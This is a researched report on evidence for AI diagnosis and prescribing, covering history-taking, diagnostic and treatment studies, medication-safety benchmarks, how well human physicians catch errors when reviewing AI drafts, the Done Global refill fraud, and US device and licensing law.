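To prescribe safely for the woman with a reading of 152/94, software has to learn that she takes ibuprofen and might be pregnant, work out whether she really has hypertension, choose a suitable treatment, and recognise a prescription that would harm her. Researchers usually test only one or two of these abilities at a time, so software can score well and still be weak at a step that wasn't tested. If software got each of the four steps right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent and not corrected later, it would get all four right for only about 81% of patients.

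### Taking a history

Language models do far better when someone else has already collected the facts. Bean and colleagues showed this in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, which Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers gave them the written case. When members of the public talked to the models instead, the figure fell below 34.5%, and the participants did no better than a control group without AI. Poor history-taking did not explain all of the drop, because the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation but the final decision did not include it.

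Tests on written cases overstate AI performance because the case writer has already supplied the relevant history. A case about bleeding around the brain will usually mention that the headache peaked within seconds, whereas a real patient may say only that her head has hurt since yesterday. Real patients may also forget to mention a drug, misunderstand a question or play down a symptom.

Models seem to do little to compensate for an incomplete history by being more cautious. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study by Auger and Scott of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models were right 97.5% of the time with a complete history. When the researchers cut the history to 20% of its content, the share of cases that models identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

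Sivanathan and colleagues blame the way developers train these models, arguing that neither predicting text nor later training to give answers people like rewards a model for asking about a dangerous symptom nobody has mentioned. They conclude that language models are not yet safe for autonomous triage, meaning deciding without a clinician how urgently a new patient needs care. Eight of the 13 authors work at the company Atman Labs, and the paper declares no conflict of interest. If Atman sells an alternative to general-purpose models, it would benefit from this conclusion, so the argument deserves more caution than the published figures it rests on.

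Better design may fix part of the problem. In Breda and colleagues' randomised study of 13,917 people, AI agents that completed a systematic interview before diagnosing were more accurate than agents that let the user lead. They were also more accurate than clinicians who worked from the same dialogue but could not ask their own questions. However, in another experiment that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, simply telling a model to ask more questions lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

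Doctors still seem to interview patients better than AI does when the consultation is spoken. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary-care physicians with an "AI co-clinician" and an OpenAI voice model in 120 telehealth consultations, 30 in each of four arms. The physicians equalled or beat the co-clinician in every area. Some of the largest gaps were in empathy and in asking about past illnesses and other symptoms. The physicians also scored higher on listing possible diagnoses (84% against 73%) and on management plans (90% against 82%), but with so few consultations these two differences could be due to chance.

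One response is to build tests in which the software must gather the information itself. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), the system receives only the first complaint and must obtain the rest from a simulated patient. This is more realistic than giving it a complete written case, but the developers say they did not design the benchmark to estimate effectiveness in real patients or to support autonomous use.

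Studies of AI interviews with real patients have so far selected those patients carefully. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a system that had earlier done well with patient-actors, in a primary-care clinic. Sivanathan and colleagues report that it interviewed 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and each patient had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it. These precautions are sensible for a first trial, but patients also come to unstaffed clinics with emergencies they don't recognize, such as chest pain they mistake for indigestion.

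### Naming the diagnosis

Current software is probably better at naming the disease than at any other clinical task. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a medical system called Doctorina with physicians and four general-purpose models. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. On 150 cases, the general models scored between 66.7% (Gemini) and 78.7% (Kimi). The gap between Kimi and Doctorina was small enough that it could be due to chance, so specialised medical software may offer little advantage on this task.

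The physicians' score rose to 85% under a looser standard that also accepted the alternative diagnoses listed in the reference answer. Doctorina scored 97.3% under the same standard. Many of the physicians' "wrong" answers were therefore conditions that the reference answer treated as reasonable possibilities. Such a mistake is less worrying if the next step is a test that can tell the possibilities apart than if it is a prescription.

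Saenz and colleagues tested an autonomous primary-care system on real telemedicine patients in 2026. Sivanathan and colleagues report that its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 visits where the system's confidence passed a preset threshold. Below the threshold, the match was 87%. The threshold is defensible as a trigger for escalation, and it removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one. But the study also excluded visits with several unrelated problems or no fairly definite diagnosis, which a service open to everyone would have to handle.

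Software can also have excellent average accuracy while missing the few diseases that kill quickly. Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model did better than attending physicians at every stage of real emergency department cases, but was not significantly better at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model also worked from notes that clinicians had written and tidied.

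### Choosing a treatment

Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first renewal pilot, makes the best-known claim about treatment. Its website cites 99.2% agreement with board-certified clinicians on treatment plans in 500 real cases, under the heading "Accurate Answers". The number comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), a preprint by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, who all own shares in the company.

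The cases were 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first had a text conversation with Doctronic's software, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician with access to that note then spoke to the patient by video and wrote a second one. An OpenAI model, which the preprint calls GPT-4.0, compared the notes and judged the two plans compatible in 496 cases. The preprint describes Doctronic's software as more than 100 cooperating agents but doesn't name the language models behind them.

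The judge used a loose definition of a match. Its instructions, printed in the appendix, allowed different drugs of a similar class. Two plans also matched if one contained everything important in the other plus more, or if only one called for a test before the same treatment.

One of the preprint's examples shows how a match between treatment plans can hide a safety problem. A 66-year-old woman had a sore throat with a white coating, and both notes diagnosed thrush, a yeast infection. The clinician prescribed an antifungal mouthwash. The software suggested the same mouthwash plus ibuprofen for the pain, although its note listed valsartan and hydrochlorothiazide among her medicines. Ibuprofen taken with those two blood pressure drugs can injure the kidneys, so a pharmacist would have good reason to query it. The judge counted the plans as a match and gave the notes 8 out of 10 for similarity.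 The clinician had also learned that the woman had just taken an antibiotic, a common trigger for thrush, but the software's note doesn't mention it.

In another example, the software diagnosed a viral sore throat and recommended a swab, with amoxicillin if the swab showed strep. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just had strep and decided to treat the patient for it straight away. The plans again counted as a match. The software's advice to test first was reasonable, but it required a swab, which an app can't take, while the clinician's plan would start antibiotics that day.

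Matching diagnoses were less common than matching plans. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and at least one of its four diagnoses matched in 95.4%. In 19 cases the judge accepted the treatment plans even though none of the diagnoses matched. Hayat and colleagues explain that some clinicians had recorded only a symptom. This is plausible, but a human reader should have checked those cases before they counted towards a safety figure.

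Disagreement with the clinician didn't always mean the software was wrong. A physician reviewed 97 cases in which the leading diagnoses appeared to differ, and preferred the software's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. In 36 the diagnoses were really the same, and in 17 the physician couldn't decide. In one case, the clinician had advised a woman with pain in her side after a urinary infection to take ibuprofen and watch for new symptoms. The reviewer preferred the software's plan of urine tests and a scan. But the reviewer could recognise which notes came from the software, and nobody followed the patients to see whether the software or the clinician was right.

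According to the preprint, "the findings show agreement, not accuracy", which contradicts the website's heading. The clinicians had the software's note before they saw the patient, so it may also have influenced their decisions. The figure therefore can't show how often the software would have been right by itself.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter definition of agreement in a similar setting. It examined 461 virtual urgent-care visits from the summer of 2024 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. The software and the physician agreed in only 56.8% of them.

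| Difference between the two plans | Doctronic | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Another drug of the same class | Match | No match |
| A laboratory test in one plan only, followed by the same treatment | Match | No match |
| Everything in the other plan, plus another prescription drug | Match | No match |
| Conservative care in one plan, emergency surgery in the other | No match | No match |

The gap between 99.2% and 56.8% therefore doesn't show that Doctronic has the better software. Zeltzer and colleagues also asked physicians to rate the quality of the decisions, which is more useful. The reviewers rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67.1%. They considered 2.8% of the software's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', a difference that could be due to chance.

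The software did especially well with urinary symptoms, where it more often recommended the right tests. Physicians were better at noticing when a patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call, and at diagnoses that depended on seeing the patient.

This study is the best evidence that software can choose treatment about as well as a doctor for a narrow set of common complaints, but it has serious limits. K Health's software uses statistical models and fixed rules, not a language model, and has access to the patient's health record. The study excluded 133 uncertain cases in which the software withheld its recommendations. K Health paid for the study, its employees helped rate the cases, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software. The treating physicians could also see the software's suggestions if they scrolled down, and nobody knows how often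 they did.

Treatment errors also include omissions, which are hard to see in a prescription. On a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, 76.6% of the models' errors were omissions, such as not ordering a test that the patient needed. A pharmacist can question a wrong drug, but has nothing to question if the software fails to send a patient to hospital when it should.

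### Spotting an unsafe prescription

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to Utah's renewals. In it, gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, reviewed the medicines of 277 adults in north-west England from their coded health records. The model had to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose a specific remedy for each problem, and an experienced clinician marked the answers.

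The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it both identified all of a patient's problems and proposed the right remedy for only 71 of the 206, about a third. Including the patients it correctly did not flag, its answer was fully correct in 46.9% of cases.

This result is strong for software that decides which patients need a doctor, but poor for software that changes the medicines itself. The perfect detection rate is probably an overestimate, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the case. The 46.9% would probably be higher in an ordinary group of patients, because the researchers chose many complicated ones.

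Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five types. Only 25 were factual errors.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence with too little information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without asking the specialist |
| Following a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting all the heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
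| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate when together they made up the intended dose |
| Factual error | 25 | Mistaking an angina drug for an opioid |
| Right aim, unsafe method | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging an alternative |

The model's instructions included warnings that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and that patients near the end of life may need different treatment, but it still made mistakes on both points. A company that finds such an error therefore can't assume that adding a warning to the instructions will fix it.

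The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm if someone followed the advice without checking it. One failure, which involved abruptly stopping a heart drug, could have caused severe harm.

The model's answers also varied between runs. When the researchers reran the records of patients it had not flagged at first, it left only 62.9% of them unflagged on average. In a renewal service, two patients with identical files could get different decisions.

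*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models avoid a dangerous drug when they have to choose a medicine. Each of its 2,443 generated consultations offered three options: an irrelevant medicine, one that treated the symptoms but was unsafe for that patient, and one that was effective and safe. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1, the best of the eight models, chose the safe drug in 59.3% of cases where the patient had a condition that made the more obvious drug unsafe, and in 38.1% of cases where the danger was an interaction with another medicine. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%, respectively. The models averaged 28.2% on interactions, worse than guessing, probably because the unsafe drug fits the symptoms so well.

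These scores are alarming but may exaggerate the problem. Zhao and colleagues generated the cases with a language model and used GPT-4 to select the most realistic ones. They counted a drug as safe if their database didn't link it to the risk in question, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

A comparison with pharmacists was much more favourable to the models. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on a new set of questions about 14 types of prescription error, and gave 27 pharmacists from three hospitals a 100-question exam drawn from the same set. The leading models, including 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, matched or beat the pharmacists on some tasks. Models appear to have improved quickly, since in an earlier comparison cited in the paper, GPT-4 scored 5.23 for prescription review and pharmacists scored 9.90.

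The exam favoured the software in two ways. The pharmacists had to work without the reference books they would normally consult, and the questions came from training textbooks that may have been in the models' own training data. The cases also included all the relevant facts, such as whether the patient was pregnant, so nobody had to find them out.

The two benchmarks tested different tasks, so their results conflict less than they appear to. In the written-answer questions, Yang and colleagues gave the model a finished prescription and a list of possible errors to look for, while Zhao and colleagues asked it to choose a drug without pointing it to the danger. Software may well be better at checking a prescription than at writing a safe one. That would support using a separate automatic check like the one Doctronic plans.

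### Older patients, children and other languages

People who take many medicines have the most to gain from a good check, but the software performs worst for them. In the NHS study, its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. All three factors are so closely correlated that Normand and colleagues couldn't separate their effects. Utah's early results may therefore not hold for an 80-year-old with 12 prescriptions.

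The evidence on children is much thinner. The Doctronic, Cedars-Sinai and NHS studies covered only adults. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues includes paediatric cases, on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 48% for unsuitable conditions and 24.5% for interactions. These percentages could come from as few as 25 and 49 questions respectively, so they are very rough. The benchmark also doesn't test weight-based dosing, which children need, because its questions involve choosing between three drug names.

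Language also limits the evidence. Doctronic's 500 cases came from English-language care, and the AMIE study admitted only English speakers. Hayat and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to patients who speak other languages. A patient describing dizziness in her second language may give the software less detail, even if the model can translate every word.

Normand and colleagues tested for one form of bias by running each NHS record three times, with the patient described as White, Asian or Black. Average scores were almost identical (0.47 in each case). This suggests that the label alone doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the software works equally well for groups whose records are less complete.

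### Agreement, errors and patients' health

Agreement with a doctor is only an indirect sign that a patient will do well. If a doctor and a chatbot both prescribe antibiotics for a virus, they agree, but the patient doesn't benefit. Expert ratings, like those at Cedars-Sinai, are better because a reviewer can rate both decisions poorly. But only follow-up can show whether the patient recovered, had a side effect or ended up in hospital. None of the Doctronic, Cedars-Sinai and NHS studies included follow-up, and the 91% figure from Utah is the share of renewals that physicians endorsed, not a measure of patient outcomes.

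Two studies in Kenya came closer, although clinicians made the final decisions in both. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. According to Normand and colleagues' summary, clinicians helped by a GPT-4o system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they were doing shortly afterwards showed only small differences, which could be due to chance. Fewer errors ought to help patients eventually, but many people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, so a short follow-up is unlikely to detect the benefit.

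Sivanathan and colleagues report that in the second study, by Agweyu and colleagues at 16 clinics, the software's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. A later review confirmed no injuries as a result. Figures like 99.2% call for caution because advice can follow a guideline in general and still contain one dangerous item, as with the ibuprofen in Doctronic's thrush case.

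Research of this kind is rare. One review that Sivanathan and colleagues cite covered 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025 and found only 19 randomised trials that used real-world data prospectively. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of systems that carry out multi-step tasks, reports that most studies rely on public datasets, old records, simulations or a few expert opinions.

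Newer models may do better than many of these results suggest. The diagnostic comparison with Doctorina dates from September 2026, but the three studies of prescription safety date from 2025, and the newest model they tested is gpt-oss-120b. That model beat the smaller and medically trained models that Normand and colleagues ran on the same records, but more time to reason didn't improve its score. Most of its failures were errors of judgement rather than of fact, so a newer model's higher medical exam score wouldn't show that it avoids them. Someone would have to run the newer model on the same 277 records, preferably with a clinician who assesses each patient before seeing the model's answer.

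To find out whether autonomous prescribing is safe, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to the software or to ordinary care and follow them for months. For high blood pressure, they could compare blood pressure control, overdue kidney tests and hospital admissions. The trial would have to be large because, as with the Utah pilots, a few hundred cases can't rule out rare but serious harm.

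## What human reviewers catch and miss

Until researchers run trials like that, services depend on the approving clinician to correct the software's mistakes. A remote physician asked to sign a prescription should add a second judgement, and can phone the patient or refuse to sign. How much this review helps depends on how often the physician notices a mistake and how often they change something that was right.

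### How g-AMIE separates the interview from the decision

Google has run an unusually detailed test of remote approval. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of the company's diagnostic chatbot AMIE. The software may interview patients but not give them individual medical advice, which means any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. Each case goes through four steps:

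1. A language model takes the history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then shows the patient a summary and asks whether anything is missing.
2. A second model screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice.
3. A third writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.
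4. Later, a primary care physician opens the case in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, note and message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

This is prior review, since the patient gets no advice until a physician authorises it.

Actors played each of 60 invented patients three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 40 comparison clinicians (20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants) worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether software or a person had done the interview. Then 19 more physicians rated the results.

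| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as marked by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Raters approved of the overall result after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

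Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That is a useful saving, but a modest one for a company that wants physicians to supervise thousands of patients. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on cases handled by humans, probably because its notes were wordier. In interviews, they said the editing was mentally demanding.

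### What the reviewing physicians changed

The 93.3% acceptance rate makes the drafts look more finished than they were. In half of g-AMIE's cases, the reviewer saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan. A service that reported only how often physicians sent the message would hide most of the reviewers' work on the plans.

Reviewers' edits didn't reliably help. Of the 60 g-AMIE cases, the raters thought the edits improved the diagnosis in four and worsened it in 13. They also judged that reviewers had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

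That result is uncomfortable for anyone who treats a physician's approval as the main safeguard, but it has several innocent explanations. An edit can do more damage to a good draft than to a poor one. The reviewers had no training in the task, and many of their changes shortened the notes, for example by cutting the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Two physicians can also disagree. The study therefore gives little support to the assumption that the reviewers improved care, though it doesn't prove that they made it worse.

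Reviewers were good at catching the software's factual errors. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, as a result, rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A reviewer can find such a mistake by reading the transcript, and Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected them. Reviewers also often added advice to seek more urgent care, which both g-AMIE and the human groups tended to leave out.

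A reviewer can't correct a transcript for questions the software never asked. Examiners listed ten warning symptoms for each case, and g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of them, so over a third never entered the record the reviewer would read. The human groups covered even fewer (40% and 51.7%), and a good clinician wouldn't need to ask about every symptom.

One of the published transcripts shows how this can happen. The patient, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, took ibuprofen for headaches. The software asked many questions about her meals and heartburn. She mentioned that she had twice vomited what looked like coffee grounds, a classic sign of bleeding in the stomach, only when it asked her to add anything it had missed. That closing question worked well, but the software then told her to expect instructions by email. A real patient might have bled all night if her physician didn't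 open the case until the next morning.

The cockpit made that problem worse because reviewers could only send the message or request a follow-up. They later asked for ways to call the patient, order tests or send an ambulance. Their acceptance rate may have been high partly because they had no better option.

The patients were actors typing scripted histories with known answers, and the comparison clinicians had never worked under such a ban. The software ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, so a current system might write better drafts. Google also paid for the study and employed its authors. The most important limitation for judging automation bias is that the reviewers were blinded. Reviewers who don't know that software wrote a note can't defer to it for that reason, whereas a physician in a live service always knows.

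### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE ran on newer Gemini 2.5 models and interviewed 100 real patients before their appointments. The physicians who watched live never had to stop a conversation. They stepped in to comment three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek urgent help, and once to correct a surgery date that the software had placed in the future.

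AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in safety, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper.

Clinicians in the study also returned surveys on 60 appointments, and for 16 of them they reported having no chance to look at the transcript or summary beforehand. Research staff had to email the documents, so a better computer link would probably reduce the number. The lapse did little harm in this clinic because the clinician was about to see the patient anyway. In a service where reading the file is the whole review, it would mean the clinician signed off without any review.

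Live supervision is the safest of these arrangements, but it saves no physician time because each conversation occupies one physician. The French company Alan has tried an intermediate arrangement, in which a general practitioner must rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. A doctor's response would reach the woman with the bleeding stomach much sooner than an email the next day, but the service can grow only as fast as it hires doctors.

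### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias directly by giving clinicians advice that is known to be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues did this with written cases. Systematically biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

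Explanations can even make matters worse. In another study that *AI Consilium* cites, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors. But Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom Vedadi's team cites, found that explanations can reduce overreliance. The difference probably depends on whether the explanation makes a mistake easier to check or just makes it sound better. The second is a particular risk with language models because their explanations are fluent.

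In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, specialists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw the software's estimate. They changed their judgement to agree with the software in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong judgement and 38 overturned a right one.

The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560). Because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, the specialists must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make them accept wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors bigger.

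*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) is more encouraging. In its randomised crossover trial, the software was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the wrong answer and were less accurate as a result. Overall, the software's help improved accuracy more often than it reduced it.

Both experiments probably understate the risk in remote prescribing. A pathologist can compare the software's output with the tissue on the screen, but a physician reviewing a renewal has only the patient's answers to questions the software selected, often in a summary the software generated.

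*AI Consilium* describes three trials that tested a related question, whether physicians and language models do better together than either does alone. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and in 2025 that it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help did improve diagnosis. In the 2025 and 2026 trials, physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI working alone. Physicians who only sign off quickly on an AI's decision are unlikely to add more accuracy than physicians who were invited to think the case through.

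AI advice can also make physicians more accurate on average while leading them to rely on it too much, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states. Advice that is usually right may help in most cases and still mislead the physician in the few where it is wrong, which are the cases a reviewer is there to catch.

Experience does not guarantee good review. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes had supervised other clinicians before, yet they made more diagnoses worse than better. Whether warnings help is less clear. A general reminder that software can be wrong seems unlikely to achieve much, since most physicians already know that. A specific warning, such as "no kidney test on file", helps the reviewer know where to look, but the software can display that warning only if it has detected the gap.

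### Why review gets weaker with practice

Workload is the best-established cause of careless checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip their own check of automated advice when their minds are already busy. A target of 60 cases an hour keeps reviewers that busy and leaves them a minute to read each conversation.

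The way physicians are paid can make their reviews worse. A physician paid only for approvals loses money by refusing a prescription, and loses more by first spending ten minutes on the phone with the patient. A fee for every case, whatever the decision, removes the incentive to approve but still rewards speed. Hourly pay removes both incentives, but reviewers still have a reason to rush if the company dismisses slow ones.

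Rare errors are hard to catch, even for well-paid physicians with plenty of time. A reviewer who has read 90 sound renewals in a row has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. If a service drafts 10,000 prescriptions a month and 1% would harm the patient, a reviewer who catches half of the harmful ones lets 50 through. The other rows of the table vary the share of harmful prescriptions and the share the reviewer catches.

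| Harmful drafts per 10,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful prescriptions that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 400 | 80% | 80 |

The last two rows show how better software can fail to make patients safer. If the software's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, but reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, 80 patients still get a harmful prescription. These catch rates are invented, and nobody has published one for a live prescribing service.

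Even a reviewer who catches half of the harmful prescriptions spends nearly seven hours of physician time for each one stopped, since reviewing 10,000 cases at two minutes each takes about 333 hours. This is a strong commercial argument for reviewing only a sample of cases.

Reviewers can also introduce errors, as g-AMIE's reviewers seem to have done. If the physician turns one in 200 of the 9,900 sound drafts, out of 10,000, into a harmful prescription, that adds about 50 harmful prescriptions and cancels the benefit of review. Asking for a blood test is far less likely to do harm than changing a drug or dose, so a reviewer who can only approve, ask for more information or refuse is safer in this respect than one who rewrites the plan.

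The agreement rate can't show whether any of this is happening. If 100 of 10,000 drafts are harmful, a physician who approves every draft unread agrees with the software 100% of the time, while one who catches half of the harmful drafts and never objects to a sound one agrees 99.5% of the time. Both rates would meet the requirements of Legion Health's Utah pilot, which calls for agreement above 98% and then above 99%.

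### Signatures without review at Done Global

A licensed clinician's signature on a prescription does not guarantee proper oversight. Done Global, a Californian company, sold online treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by subscription. Its prescribers were human, and the case was not about AI. In November 2025, DEA (2025) announced the convictions of its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, for illegally distributing the stimulant Adderall and conspiring to commit health care fraud.

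On 7 July 2026, the Justice Department announced that Ruthia He had been sentenced to six years in prison and Brody to two, each with a fine of $1 million. According to the announcement, in IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), the company obtained the signatures by paying up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed an Adderall prescription every 30 seconds. It dismissed or refused to hire those who would not cooperate, and it capped first visits at half the usual length.

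After the first visit, an "auto-refill" feature generated a message that the patient wanted more, and a clinician signed the refill. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Clinicians kept authorising refills for patients in involuntary psychiatric care and for some who had died. Brody himself prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people, about 60 each, without evaluating any of them or opening any of their records.

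In December 2025 a grand jury also indicted the company and a Florida medical practice. These charges are still allegations. The Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* gives the total as more than 40 million pills, while the sentencing announcement gives it as more than 37 million.

Done was a criminal scheme involving addictive drugs. Utah's pilots exclude controlled medicines, and nobody has accused the companies in them of anything similar. But Done's refill queue had the same basic design as a legitimate one, in which a system prepares the request and a remote clinician approves it. A patient could not have told from a finished prescription which kind of queue it came from.

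The warnings came from people outside that queue. Clinical leaders told He and Brody that they were breaking the law, and three mothers testified that they had begged the company to stop prescribing to their children. National pharmacy chains began blocking Done's prescriptions over safety concerns, and the company set up a second business to get around the blocks. A pharmacy chain can see a suspicious pattern across thousands of prescriptions, even when each one carries a valid signature.

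### Testing the reviewers

In a blind second reading, a physician decides what to do before seeing what the software recommends. Unlike Utah's use of a second physician only for disputed cases, this can also reveal bad prescriptions that the first reader approved. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research showing that a second reader improves accuracy and safety but greatly increases workload. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that forcing people to think for themselves can reduce overreliance on AI.

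The evidence that the order of opinions matters is weaker. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. The specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* committed to an estimate before they saw the software's, and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. Blind reading probably works best if the physician's first answer stands unless someone gives a reason for changing it.

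A blind second review still depends on the software if the physician works from its summary. If a woman on lisinopril mentions ibuprofen in the conversation and the summary leaves it out, both physicians will miss it. Giving the second physician the transcript would fix this case. If the software never asked about painkillers, someone has to phone her to find out, and a service could make such calls to a small random share of patients.

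Seeded test cases measure the reviewers instead of the software. The company, or preferably the regulator, adds invented patients with known errors to the queue and counts how many of the errors the physicians catch. Airport security does the same by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The method is especially useful when real errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 real cases to encounter 50 errors, and nobody would know how many the reviewer had missed. If a physician caught 25 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 36% and 64%.

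No trial seems to have tested whether seeding cases with deliberate errors makes clinicians review AI prescriptions more carefully. Experiments on automation bias do show that planted errors can be used to measure the problem. For seeding to work, the seeded cases must never reach a pharmacy, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them. The cases should also include the hardest kind of error to catch, a missing question in a file that looks normal, such as when nobody asked a woman of 30 whether she might be pregnant.

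Independent reviewers address the incentives, but the evidence for them is also indirect. Done shows what can happen when a company chooses, pays and dismisses the people who check it, but not how much an outside physician would catch. The g-AMIE study offers a better hint. Its separate panel found fault with how reviewers had handled the patient's message in 26 of 60 cases, a problem the acceptance rate did not reveal. Outside reviewers may know the software less well and read more slowly, and they are also prone to automation bias. A regulator that hires them should therefore seed their queue as well, and pay them by the hour.

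## Legal permission to diagnose and prescribe

The physician's name on an AI-generated prescription has a legal purpose as well as a clinical one. American law allows only licensed people to prescribe, and no chatbot has a state licence, so a licensed person has to take responsibility for each order, even one they never read. Whether that is enough depends on two bodies of law that developed separately, one for medical products and one for medical professionals.

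### Approving a product and licensing a person

Under federal law, most software that diagnoses or treats disease is a medical device. The developer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the product is for and, unless the risk is low, persuade the agency that it is safe and effective enough for that use. State law treats diagnosis and prescribing as acts of a person, who needs a licence that the state can revoke.

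Permission to sell a medical device does not include permission to prescribe, or vice versa. If the FDA clears a program that detects eye disease in photographs, the company may sell it, but the clearance doesn't authorise the program to prescribe eye drops. A doctor's licence doesn't allow her to market an unauthorised device.

The division causes little trouble while a clinician makes the decision. Congress relied on the clinician's role when it exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must make its recommendations to a health professional who is able to review the basis for them independently and not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

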